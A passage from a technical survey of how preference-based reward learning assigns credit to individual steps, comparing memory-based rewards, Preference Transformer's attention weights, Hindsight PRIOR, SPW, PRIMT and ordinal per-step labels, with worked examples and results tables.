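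The embedding design reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from the final memory alone. It produces no step rewards during training, so Early and colleagues compute them afterwards by predicting the return after every step and taking the differences, as in the peak-end calculation above. The instance design computes a reward from the memory at every step and sums these rewards, so training adjusts them directly. The third design adds a skip connection that passes the current state and action straight to the part of the network that outputs the reward, so the memory only needs to hold information that the current step doesn't provide.

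They tested all four on Key and four other tasks. In Timer, each step in the treasure zone subtracts a point during the first 50 steps and adds a point afterwards. In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side. Charger replaces the key with a charging zone, and the longer the program stays there, the more it earns for each step in the treasure zone, up to 1 point per step. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

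Each cell below gives the mean squared error in the return, then the error in the step rewards. The Lunar Lander figures use a different scale and cover only the best five of ten training runs.

| Task | Memoryless baseline | Embedding LSTM | Instance LSTM | Instance LSTM with skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.15 / 101.8 | 7.31 / 0.263 | 0.61 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.2 / 0.068 | 13.0 / 3.03 | 11.1 / 0.069 | 5.31 / 0.026 |
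| Key | 7.76 / 0.011 | 0.36 / 0.010 | 0.49 / 0.002 | 0.39 / 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.78 / 0.025 | 0.69 / 0.037 | 0.63 / 0.005 | 0.13 / 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.30 / 7.48 | 0.42 / 120.2 | 1.22 / 9.34 | 0.50 / 7.37 |

Memory clearly helps predict the returns. On Key, the baseline typically misses the return by about 2.8 points (an error of 7.76), while the skip-connection model typically misses by about 0.6 (an error of 0.39).

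A model can learn from the labels how good whole trajectories are and still assign credit to the wrong steps. The embedding model predicts returns on Key slightly better than any other model, yet its step rewards are about as inaccurate as the baseline's, and on Timer they are hundreds of times worse. The instance model predicts returns far better than the baseline on Timer and clearly better on Moving, but its step rewards are no better on either.

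Part of the reason is that memory gives a model new ways to get the rewards for single steps wrong without affecting the totals. On Key, a model could count treasure steps and give 2 points for every second one instead of 1 point for each. The return would be right when the count is even and off by 1 when it is odd. This is potential shaping again, with a potential that depends on the memory as well as the state. Early and colleagues allowed a memory of only two numbers, which limits such errors but doesn't rule them out.

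### Why the policy must see the memory too

A history-dependent reward is of limited use to a policy that does not take the history as input. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft should stay on the pad for 50 steps and then leave. Its position, speed and leg contacts are the same at the 10th step on the pad as at the 50th, so a policy with only these inputs cannot reliably time the take-off.

In Key, the problem appears in the value function. If half of the program's visits to the treasure come after it has picked up the key, a treasure step appears to be worth about 0.5 points on average, and going straight to the treasure looks worthwhile. As the program does this more often, a smaller share of its visits come after picking up the key, and the estimate falls towards 0. A policy might still happen to find a route that passes through the key zone on the way to the treasure, but the state doesn't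 record why that route earns points.

State augmentation solves this problem by adding the memory to the state. At each step, the trained LSTM updates the memory h and computes the reward, and the policy receives both the environment's state and the new h. The memory resets to h₀ at the start of every episode. The reward is Markovian in this enlarged state, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

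The same idea appears in work on reward machines, which replace the list of numbers with a finite set of memory states and rules for moving between them. For Key, two memory states are enough, one with the key and one without it. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) formally defines reward machines. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) defines the policy on pairs (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the machine's state.

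To test what happens without augmentation, Early and colleagues gave some programs the true reward but not the true hidden state, and these programs did poorly. Of the learned models, the one with the skip connection led to the best policies overall. On Timer and Lunar Lander, its policies beat those trained with the true reward and the true hidden state.

The Lunar Lander result is hard to explain by accuracy alone. Only the programs trained with the skip-connection model reliably learned to hover, although the embedding model predicted returns slightly better. Programs trained with the instance model almost never hovered, although its reward error was not much higher than the skip-connection model's. Early and colleagues suggest that the skip-connection model had learned a memory that was easier for the policy to use, and that some of its reward errors may have helped.

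### From exact returns to human comparisons

Programs with access to the true reward generated all of these labels, and each label was an exact return instead of a comparison. There were 5,000 labelled trajectories for each of the four smaller tasks and 9,762 for Lunar Lander. The human experiments on simulated robots used only 700 comparisons.

Early and colleagues tested one kind of human error by swapping labels between trajectories. With one exception, the skip-connection model stayed more accurate than the baseline trained on perfect labels until they had swapped at least 30% of its labels. But they knew in advance that a memory of two numbers would be enough for every task. For Lunar Lander they also used the fact that all true rewards were positive, and many training runs still got stuck at a poor solution.

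In principle, switching to comparisons only requires replacing the squared error with the cross-entropy loss on pairs, and the return equation stays the same. But only certain combinations of comparisons show that the reward needs memory. In Key, a plain sum implies that a visit to the treasure adds the same amount with or without the key. A plain sum can fit data showing that raters prefer key and treasure to the key alone, or data showing that they don't care about the treasure when there is no key, but not both.

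Short clips make this harder. If a clip starts after the program has picked up the key, nothing in the clip shows the rater or the model that the program has it, and the model's memory starts at h₀, as if the program had no key. Longer clips therefore suit a reward with memory better, despite their drawbacks.

*RLAF* (2025) learns history-dependent rewards from comparisons of segments. Its labels come from an automaton, a small rule-based machine that tracks progress through a task, so it doesn't show how well such rewards can be learned from people. Kim and colleagues' *Preference Transformer* learns from human comparisons, but it uses attention over earlier steps instead of a memory passed from one step to the next.

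## The view that attention can learn which moments counted

An LSTM lets the reward for a step depend on what came before it, but all the rewards still count equally in the total. A rater might not judge that way, and could reject three seconds of a robot crossing a maze because of one wrong turn. Kim and colleagues designed Preference Transformer to learn two things from the same comparisons: a reward for every step and a weight for how much that step counts. To support the idea of unequal weights, they cite Kahneman's work and an eye-tracking study of people playing Atari games. The players took longer to react, and moved their eyes more, in states that could bring a large reward or penalty. (They were playing, though, and not judging somebody else's play.)

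### How Preference Transformer works

The model reads a segment of H steps (H = 100 in all the experiments). The first stage is a causal transformer, the architecture used in GPT language models, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For each step t, it produces a list of 256 numbers, xₜ, that summarises the segment up to and including that step. This list serves the same purpose as the LSTM's memory, but the transformer can access earlier steps directly.

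The second stage is the preference attention layer, which computes a query, a key and a value from each xₜ. The value is a single number, rₜ, rather than the list of numbers used in an ordinary transformer, and it serves as the reward for step t. Because xₜ contains no information about later steps, rₜ does not depend on them.

Attention in this layer runs in both directions, so every position attends to the whole segment. Write aᵢₜ for the attention weight that position i gives to step t. The output at position i is the average of the rewards under these weights, and the segment's score S is the average of all H outputs. Rearranging the sum gives

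S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H, where wₜ = (a₁ₜ + a₂ₜ + … + a_Hₜ) / H.

The importance weight wₜ is therefore the average attention that step t receives. All the weights are positive, and they add up to 1. Here is the calculation for a segment of three steps:

| | Turn | Fall | Lying on the floor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from position 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Attention from position 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.65 |
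| Attention from position 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.95 |
| **Importance weight** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| **Reward** | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | |
| **Weight × reward** | 0 | −1.2 | −0.1 | **S = −1.3** |

The rest of the method uses the standard model and its loss, with scores in place of returns. Kim and colleagues describe the summed-reward model as the special case in which every weight is 1 and the rewards ignore history. But in the layer itself, equal weights are 1/H each, so S is the average reward instead of the sum. This makes no difference for segments of equal length, since the rewards can be H times larger.

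The weights also change how training spreads credit, because each comparison pushes a step's reward in proportion to the step's weight rather than pushing every reward in the clip equally. If the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.88, the push is 0.084 for a step with weight 0.7 and 0.012 for a step with weight 0.1. Training adjusts the weights at the same time. It tends to move weight towards steps with above-average rewards in a preferred clip, and towards steps with below-average rewards in a rejected one. These changes reinforce each other, because a step that gains weight in a preferred clip also gains reward faster. This lets the model concentrate credit on a few moments, but it could also turn a chance difference early in training into a spike in credit.

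### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues trained policies on fixed collections of recordings and labelled the comparisons themselves. They used 100 comparisons for each medium-sized maze, 1,000 for each large one, and 100 or 500 for the other tasks. Most tasks took them ten minutes or less to label. Each score below is an average of 8 runs, and they trained every policy with the same algorithm.

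| Tasks | True reward | Markovian model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot finds its way to a goal) | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Manipulation (a robot arm lifts or moves an object) | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

In the first two rows, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The last row gives success rates in per cent.

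Preference Transformer's advantage over the Markovian model on AntMaze is large and appears in all four versions of the task. On locomotion, most of its advantage comes from one of the four datasets, where a one-legged hopper scored 11.6 with the Markovian model and 84.5 with Preference Transformer. Over the other three datasets, the Markovian model averaged 79.4 and Preference Transformer averaged 83.5. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) used the same human labels and raised the Markovian model's hopper score from 11.6 to 70.2 by tuning the model more carefully and augmenting its data. Comparisons on other benchmarks, such as *Uni-RLHF* (2024), gave mixed results.

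Kim and colleagues also compared the trained AntMaze policies by eye. Over 40 trials, they preferred the behaviour of the policy trained with Preference Transformer to that of either alternative. They did not know which policy had produced which trajectory, but they had also labelled the training data, and they skipped pairs in which both robots failed.

In another demonstration, the hopper learned from 300 comparisons to do a double backflip in a single jump. Kim and colleagues show on their project page that a hopper trained on the same comparisons with a Markovian reward struggled to land. The reward for this task has to reflect how many times the hopper has already rotated. So the result is good evidence for rewards with memory, but it doesn't show that unequal weights helped.

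The AntMaze result has a similar problem. Preference Transformer differs from the LSTM model in both its network and its weights, and from the Markovian model in its use of history as well. Its results with a scripted teacher suggest that the weights may not be the main reason it does better. That teacher always picks the segment with the higher sum of true rewards, so every step counts equally. Preference Transformer still averaged 50.0 on AntMaze, compared with 26.3 for the Markovian model and 39.0 for the LSTM. This advantage cannot have come from learning which moments the teacher weighted more heavily, because there were none. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history produced a better-shaped reward.

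Evidence from a later model supports the same conclusion. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) processes states and actions in separate transformers before combining them. It gives each step a history-dependent reward and sums these rewards, with no importance weights outside the network. With 100 human comparisons per task, it averaged 56.4 on AntMaze, compared with 41.1 for Preference Transformer.

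Raters and scripted teachers often disagreed about the same pair of segments. In one AntMaze pair, the scripted teacher preferred the robot closer to the goal, which had flipped onto its back, while the human rater preferred the other robot. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading. But the disagreement isn't evidence that raters weight moments unequally, because raters had written instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal, and the scripted teacher's reward left this out. A plain sum of rewards that included a penalty for lying upside down could give the same preference as the rater here.

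### Do the weights mark critical events?

The evidence that the weights identify important moments comes mainly from plots. Kim and colleagues plot the reward and the importance weight along two segments from a large maze. The weight spikes when the robot turns right towards the goal in the successful segment and when it flips over in the failed one. The reward instead rises as the robot approaches the goal and stays low while it struggles in a corner. Further examples on video show the weight as a coloured border around the picture.

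These spikes are plausible, and raters were instructed to penalise flipping over. But two segments are too few to show how often spikes coincide with important events, or how often important events occur without a spike. The raters did not mark the moments that decided their choices, so there was nothing to compare the spikes with. It is also easy to find a meaning for a spike after seeing it. Zhao and colleagues plot a failed attempt to close a window, in which the attention weight rises as the robot arm reaches for the handle and rises further when the arm gets stuck and swings about aimlessly. They interpret both rises as moments that influence human preferences, but together the two rises cover nearly the whole clip.

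Gao and colleagues re-examined Preference Transformer in 2025 and were more sceptical. They argue that its weights are hard to interpret because they are learned only from labels on whole segments. In a task where a robot arm closes a box, they found that Preference Transformer's reward curve varied more than the plain model's, which was nearly flat, but was still far from the true reward.

A better test uses scores calculated by a known rule. In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a model with almost the same attention layer on simulated robots. Their labels were exact numerical scores, one for every 25 steps in the example they plot. The learned weights stayed close to equal when the score was a plain sum of the true rewards, but peaked at the steps with the highest rewards when the score depended mostly on those. So this kind of layer can recover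 unequal weights from whole-segment labels, at least in favourable conditions.

However, the conditions were very favourable. The second scoring rule was a weighted sum with softmax weights, the same form that the attention layer computes. An exact score also provides much more information than a comparison. The program could collect new scored segments throughout training, while Preference Transformer had between 100 and 1,000 human choices per task.

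### The policy learns from a different quantity

Preference Transformer uses the importance weights only to predict the rater's choice. To assign a reward to a step for policy training, Kim and colleagues give the model the last 100 steps and use the unweighted reward at the final position, rₜ. The policy therefore learns to maximize the plain sum of the rewards, although the model was trained to predict the rater's choices from the weighted sum.

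These two quantities can rank behaviours differently. Suppose a robot hesitates and then turns towards the goal in clip A, while in clip B it runs quickly and then flips over. Each clip has three steps, and the model gives most of the weight to the last step.

| | Rewards | Weights | Weighted sum | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 1, 1, 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Clip B | 3, 3, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.4 | 7 |

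The weighted sums differ by 2, so the model predicts that 88% of raters will prefer clip A. But training a policy on the step rewards would favor the behavior in clip B. More uneven weights allow more such reversals. If all the weights are equal, the two rankings are always the same.

A step's weight depends on the whole segment, including what happens after the step, which makes it hard to solve the problem by multiplying each reward by its weight. The same step can also belong to as many as 100 different segments, depending on where the trajectory is cut, and can have a different weight in each. A reward that changes with later events doesn't fit ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward for a step is settled once the step is over. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy training to future work.

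*PrefO2O* (2026) instead trains a reward model to score whole segments, then sets the reward for each step to the score of the most recent segment-length window. The policy therefore learns from the same kind of score that was fitted to the labels. But credit is delayed and spread out, since a fall can affect the reward at every step until it leaves the window.

Another mismatch in Preference Transformer is that its rewards depend on up to 100 earlier steps, while the policy sees only the current state. When Kim and colleagues added the previous step's predicted reward to the state, the AntMaze average dropped from 49.4 to 37.8 and the locomotion average from 83.7 to 76.9. They attribute this to the policy-learning algorithm, whose settings were chosen for ordinary states. A single number may also convey too little of the relevant history.

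The policies performed well on AntMaze despite all this, so we can't judge from their scores whether the importance weights are right.

### How weight and reward can trade off

Each step contributes its weight times its reward to the score, and different weights and rewards can have the same product. A weight of 0.7 with a reward of 2 contributes 1.4, and so does a weight of 0.25 with a reward of 5.6. Suppose a segment contains one important turn, and all its other steps earn equal rewards.

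| | Weight of the turn | Reward of the turn | Total weight of the other steps | Reward of each other step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 5.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Both models make the same prediction about this segment. A plot of the weights would show a spike nearly three times as high in model 1 as in model 2, and a plot of the rewards would show the opposite pattern. The policies could differ too. If a robot has to choose between making the turn and taking three extra ordinary steps, the steps earn more reward under model 1 (3 points against 2) and the turn earns more under model 2 (5.6 against 1.2).

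This freedom has limits. The weights add up to 1, so a smaller weight for the turn means larger weights elsewhere, and the rewards of the other steps have to change to keep the score the same. Those rewards must also fit the labels on other segments, which gets harder as the comparisons become more varied.

Rewards can depend only on the past, while weights can also depend on what happens later, and this further constrains their values. Suppose two segments are identical up to and including a stumble, after which the robot falls in one and recovers in the other. The stumble must have the same reward in both segments, but its weight can differ. If it contributes −1.4 before a fall and −0.2 before a recovery, the first weight must be seven times the second. The size of the weights is still undetermined, because weights of 0.7 and 0.1 with a reward of −2 produce the same contributions as weights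 of 0.35 and 0.05 with a reward of −4.

In practice the labels don't reveal the contributions either, only which total is higher. And the rewards of later steps can depend on the stumble, so a higher reward for the recovery could have the same effect on the total as a lower weight for the stumble. In principle, the last reward could do all the work. It depends on every step in the segment, so a flexible enough network could make all the weights equal, set the first 99 rewards to 0, and set the last one to 100 times the segment's score. Every prediction would stay the same. Even unlimited comparisons of 100-step segments therefore couldn't prove that unequal weights are necessary. (Because policy training always takes the reward at the final position, this extreme version would reward each step with the score of the latest window, much as *PrefO2O* does.)

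The network's design and the course of training determine which of these solutions it learns, and they may well lead to simpler and more sensible ones. But 100 comparisons cover 20,000 steps, each with its own reward and weight. One network computes them all, so they don't vary independently. Still, with so few labels, the result could easily depend on the network's random starting values. Comparing the weight curves from several training runs on the same segments would be a simple way to test this.

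The weights can be ambiguous even when the rewards are fixed. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output when a sequence is long compared with the list of numbers in each value. That list had 64 numbers in the language model they studied, but it has only one in Preference Transformer, where the sequence has 100 steps. Each position's 100 attention weights only have to add up to 1 and produce the right average reward, which leaves 98 independent ways to vary them.

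*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis overlooks the size of the keys, which limits the attention weights a network can produce. This objection hardly applies to Preference Transformer, because its keys have 256 numbers, more than the number of steps in a segment.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. When each value is a single number, the remaining weights are always proportional to the rewards, so they add no separate information about importance. In the three-step example, where the rewards were 0, −2 and −0.5, the corrected weights would be 0, 0.61 and 0.15. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction, which keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1, but it also takes the values as given and so cannot settle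 the trade-off between weight and reward.

A similar ambiguity arises in work on language models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that learns both a reward for each answer and how uncertain that reward is. Multiplying all the rewards and uncertainties by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine their scale. Adding information about whether each answer exceeds two fixed levels of quality determines both quantities.

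## The view that credit needs information from outside the label

Preference Transformer learns its weights and its rewards from the same labels, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Other methods get the importance of each step from another source and use the labels only to learn the rewards. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this helps when labels are scarce, because many reward functions then fit the labels and the choice among them is arbitrary.

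This view is compatible with the theory behind the plain sum, which relies on having enough varied comparisons. The disagreement is about how many labels a project can collect. But outside information may be wrong, and labels can correct it only on the points they bear on. It mostly affects credit on the other points, where training will not reveal a mistake.

### Steps that predict the future

Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, gets its information from a world model, in this case a transformer that reads a series of states and actions and predicts the next state of the environment. The model learns from experience the program collects anyway, so it needs no labels. The method then runs each labelled segment through the model and records how much attention each step receives in the final prediction. Averaging this attention over the transformer's layers gives the step's importance,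 αₜ.

The reward model itself is an ordinary Markovian one. At each update, the method adds up its rewards for the segment to get a predicted return G, and splits G in proportion to importance. Each step's share, αₜG, becomes a target for its reward. The full loss is

cross-entropy loss + λ × average of (rₜ − αₜG)²,

where λ is a constant that balances the two parts. Here is the calculation for a segment whose current rewards are flat:

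| | Turn | Fall | Lying on the floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Importance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Target | −1.5 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −3 |

The targets add up to the same return, so they change how the model divides the total without changing its prediction for this label.

A weakness of the formula is that importance is never negative, so every target in a segment has the same sign as the return. Suppose a robot reaches its goal (a reward of 4) after bumping into someone (−1), for a return of 3. If the world model gives the bump an importance of 0.6, the target for the bump is +1.8, higher than the target for reaching the goal.

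Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), with labels from a scripted teacher. They report that it recovered 20% more reward than earlier methods on MetaWorld and 15% more on DMC. "Reward" here means how well the policy performed during training relative to a policy trained on the true reward, not how accurate the learned reward function was.

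On this scale, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66 on MetaWorld and 0.59 on DMC. Four earlier methods scored between 0.53 and 0.56 on MetaWorld and between 0.48 and 0.55 on DMC. The 20% and 15% gains match a comparison with the average of the four. Compared with the best of them, the gains are about 18% on MetaWorld and 7% on DMC. The score covers all of training, so it partly measures how fast a method learns. In the door-opening task, for example, Hindsight PRIOR reached a 100% success rate after about 350,000 steps, while the best of the others needed about 550,000.

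The ablations (tests that remove or replace one part of a method) give some idea of where the gain comes from:

- Splitting the return equally among the steps did about as well as the plain-sum method that Hindsight PRIOR builds on, and sometimes slightly better. So the gain needs uneven importance. It also suggests that pulling rewards towards a flat line does little harm to the policy.
- Replacing the importance targets with a different loss, which makes the reward model represent states as similar when they have similar rewards and futures, helped less than Hindsight PRIOR did. Knowledge of the environment's dynamics therefore explains only part of the gain.
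- With a very large λ, the program learned nothing. This is what the formula predicts, because the extra loss doesn't contain the labels and is exactly zero when every reward is zero.

They also tried to make the importance scores more uneven, which made no difference. But their formula caps the largest score at about 2.7 times the smallest, so it can only make scores more uneven if they were already nearly equal. None of the ablations used uneven scores unrelated to prediction, which would have been the most direct test of the central idea.

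### Why would a rater care about predictive steps?

The central idea is that people judge a behaviour by attending to the few steps that sum it up, and that these steps also best predict how it continues. The direct evidence is a handful of examples. In one, from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the world model attended to the point where the character leaps towards a rope, which is a sensible summary of the jump.

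There are good reasons to doubt that these importance scores reflect what the rater cared about. The world model is trained without labels, so the scores would be the same for a rater who hates jerky movements and one who cares only about speed. A robot that brushes against a person while carrying a cup may then continue exactly as before, so the contact predicts almost nothing, yet it could easily decide the rater's choice. In a Markovian environment, the latest state and action already contain everything needed to predict the next state, so attention to earlier steps is optional, and the prediction task does little to control which of those steps receive it.

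Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and say they don't expect the attention to match a person's reward function. Their results can't settle whether it does because, as in the scripted tests of Preference Transformer, there was no selective attention for the method to recover. The method's importance scores may have helped simply because predictive states in these tasks also tend to earn more reward.

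An earlier version tied importance more closely to the labels. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, combined attention from a predictive model with a second network that read both trajectories and predicted which one the teacher preferred. They measured how strongly each step affected that prediction and pushed the rewards toward the same pattern. In an 8 × 8 grid where the program had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, their method needed 40 comparisons to recover a suitable reward, while the plain-sum method needed 96.

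The setup of the grid experiment helped the method, though, because both networks received the program's position as symbols such as "at the left edge", and the goal corner had its own symbol. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, the reward learned by their method was closer to the true reward than the one learned with the plain sum (a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.82), but both led to the optimal policy.

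### Steps that resemble an expert's

Gao and colleagues take importance from a recording of an expert doing the task. Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), compares each step of a labelled segment with every step of the demonstration and finds the nearest one, counting both the state and the action. If dₜ is the distance from step t to its nearest expert step, the weight of step t in a segment of H steps is

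wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / (exp(−d₁/τ) + … + exp(−d_H/τ)).

The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. At a temperature of 0.7, which worked best, distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 give weights of about 0.72, 0.23 and 0.05. At a very high temperature, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to the plain model. The segment's score, w₁r₁ + … + w_H r_H, replaces the return in the standard formula.

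This is the same kind of weighted sum as in Preference Transformer, but the weights are fixed before reward learning starts, so the model can't offset a smaller weight with a larger reward. But if the weights are wrong, training on the labels can't correct them.

With one demonstration, SPW raised the average success rate on eight MetaWorld tasks from 45% to 62% with 100 labels, and from 42% to 69% with 200. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

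| Task | Plain sum, 100 labels | SPW, 100 labels | Plain sum, 200 labels | SPW, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out a peg | 32.8 | 45.2 | 28.4 | 63.2 |
| Close a box | 1.6 | 46.8 | 2.0 | 41.2 |
| Sweep an object | 40.4 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 74.8 |
| Sweep an object into a target | 32.4 | 57.6 | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Pull a handle | 30.0 | 53.2 | 27.4 | 59.0 |
| Turn a dial | 34.0 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 48.4 |
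| Open a drawer | 92.4 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Pull a lever | 98.0 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 98.4 |

The demonstration alone could not have produced these results. A policy that copied it closed the box in 18% of attempts and pulled the lever in 16%. A policy rewarded only for staying close to the demonstration succeeded at sweeping 54% of the time, slightly more often than SPW with 100 labels, but never pulled the lever.

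SPW's rewards also look much more like the true ones. In the peg task, Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of learned and true rewards, where 0 means identical. SPW scored 0.48, while the plain model, with its nearly flat rewards, scored 4.46. Two distributions can match even if the high rewards are at the wrong steps, so the paper's plots of single segments are more relevant. In the box and dial tasks, SPW's reward rises and falls at about the same moments as the true reward.

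They suggest that SPW works because a few key states drive human preferences. It did perform well with 200 labels from real people, closing the box in 56% of attempts and sweeping an object into a target in 70%. But it also improved on the plain sum when the labels were based on the true reward, which weights every step equally. A simpler explanation is that an expert spends time in high-reward states, so closeness to the expert is a hint about the reward itself.

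How a method uses the weights matters as much as where they come from. Gao and colleagues put the same expert weights into Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss. With 200 labels, this version succeeded in 37% of attempts at sweeping, 33% at the handle and 38% at the dial, which is far below SPW on the first two tasks and no better than the plain sum on the dial. They attribute this to a conflict between the two losses. The weights also have different effects in the two methods: in SPW, a high weight lets the label raise or lower a step's reward more, whereas in Hindsight PRIOR it gives the step a larger share of the return the model currently predicts.

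SPW's assumption fails when a mistake decides the rater's choice. An expert walker never falls, so a fall is far from every expert step and gets almost no weight. Suppose a rejected clip contains a good stride, a sharp turn and a fall, at distances of 0.2, 1 and 2 from the demonstration. The label lowers the reward of the good stride 13 times as strongly as the reward of the fall, so the model learns very slowly that falling is bad. The method is better suited to tasks where success depends on reaching a few good states, such as closing a box, than to tasks where the main thing is to avoid accidents.

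### Steps that a language model would change

A more direct way to find out whether a step mattered is to change it and compare the two versions. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the changed version. GPT-4o reads the preferred trajectory as a table of numbers and picks out steps that seem to explain the preference. It then makes one of them slightly worse, for example by adding a hesitation before a robot grasps a cube. The rest of the trajectory stays the same, apart from light smoothing of two or three steps on either side. GPT-4o then compares the two versions, and the method keeps the edit only if the original wins.

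Each edited trajectory is then the losing side of a new comparison. If the edit changes a single step, the other steps have the same rewards in both versions and cancel out of the difference in returns. The comparison therefore gives information about that step alone, which random pairs of segments almost never do.

PRIMT adds a loss with two parts. At edited steps, the loss is log(1 + exp(r_edited − r_original)), which pushes the original step's reward above the edited one's. At all other steps, it is the squared difference between the two rewards, which pushes them to be equal. When an edit changes exactly one step, the first part is identical to the standard loss on the pair and the second part is zero, so the added loss only gives these comparisons more weight. But when the smoothing has also altered neighbouring steps, the added loss assigns the difference in reward to the edited step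 rather than to its neighbours.

Wang and colleagues measured how well the learned rewards matched the true ones using R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a guess that is always the average, and negative for anything worse. Here are their results for five robot-arm tasks:

| Task | Full method | Edits without the extra loss | No edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
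| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stack a cube | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

The full method's rewards are the most accurate in every row. In two tasks, adding the edited trajectories without the extra loss made the rewards less accurate than leaving those trajectories out, perhaps because the model assigned credit to the wrong neighbours. Wang and colleagues also tested removing either part on two tasks, and success rates dropped clearly on both. The full method came close to training with a scripted teacher on most tasks and beat it on two.

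However, the training labels all came from GPT-4o, not from people. It judged trajectories from both numbers and images. The method therefore relies on GPT-4o to judge which steps matter, and having the same model check its own edits is a weak safeguard. In one example, the model working from numbers rated two attempts at opening a door as equally good, although the gripper in one had grabbed the hinge side. Differences in raters' tastes are also a problem. One edit makes the robot hold a cube for longer before releasing it, and a cautious rater might well prefer that version.

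The edits also leave out the consequences of the changed step. If the language model adds a sharp turn at step 20 of a steady walk, the edited robot keeps walking steadily from step 21 or so, even if a real robot would have fallen. The comparison can show that the turn looks bad, but not that it causes a fall. The value function can supply that link during policy training. However, the edited trajectory may still be physically impossible, and the reward model may learn to penalise safe turns.

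Some methods get information from outside the label by re-running the episode. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes one step from a successful attempt at a simulated household task and replays the remaining actions to see whether the attempt still succeeds. In one case the program opened two unrelated drawers before finding the object it needed. The replay showed that those four steps were unnecessary, though the program may have had no way of knowing that at the time. The test can't be used on failed attempts because it checks whether removing a step turns success into failure. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead returns to an intermediate point in a language model's reasoning and generates several new continuations, so that differences in the results reflect what the model did from that point. Both methods need an outcome that a program can check, so they don't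 work when the only outcome is a rater's preference.

### Asking about part of a trajectory

The remaining option is to get the extra information from the judge, by asking more specific questions. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, starts a group of trajectories from the same state and compares them at several moments. For trajectories i and j at time t, the label is

- +1 if, from time t on, i did better than j
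- 0 if they did equally well
- −1 if i did worse.

The credit for the action at time t in trajectory i is the average of its labels against all the other trajectories still running at that time. Training uses no reward model and makes actions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

Suppose robot A falls at step 40, is back on its feet by step 50, and then walks as well as robot B. A person labels which robot did better from a given step to the end, choosing B from step 1 and from step 30, and a tie from step 50. These labels show that A's actions from step 50 on didn't make its run worse than B's. They don't show which of the first 40 actions led to the fall, because every stretch that starts before the fall includes it.

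A second network, called a critic, helps with this by learning from the same labels to predict which of two states will lead to the better result. The method subtracts this prediction from the label. Robot A makes a sharp turn at step 20 and is off balance by step 30, where the critic might predict −0.9. The label is −1, so the action at step 30 gets only −0.1. At step 20, both robots are still upright, so the critic predicts 0 and the turn gets the full −1. A's good strides before the turn also get −1, and only data from other trajectories can correct that.

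These questions require many labels. Eight trajectories make 28 pairs, so comparing every pair once takes 28 labels, and doing so at each of 60 steps takes 1,680. Yu found that comparing all pairs at every tenth step was usually enough. With a tenth of the labels, the version without a critic kept at least 99% of its performance on a simulated moon landing and on a running robot called HalfCheetah. The version with a critic kept 77% on HalfCheetah.

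Even a tenth is far more than people could supply. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so three million steps of training would take about a million labels, while the early experiments with human raters used 700 comparisons per robot task. Ranking all eight trajectories at once would give 28 labels, but people would still have to make about 37,500 rankings.

The benefit depends heavily on the task. The table compares final scores over five runs for labels that cover whole trajectories and labels that cover the stretch after every step. Higher scores are better, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

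| Task | Whole-trajectory labels | Labels from every step on |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 ± 0 | 499 ± 2 |
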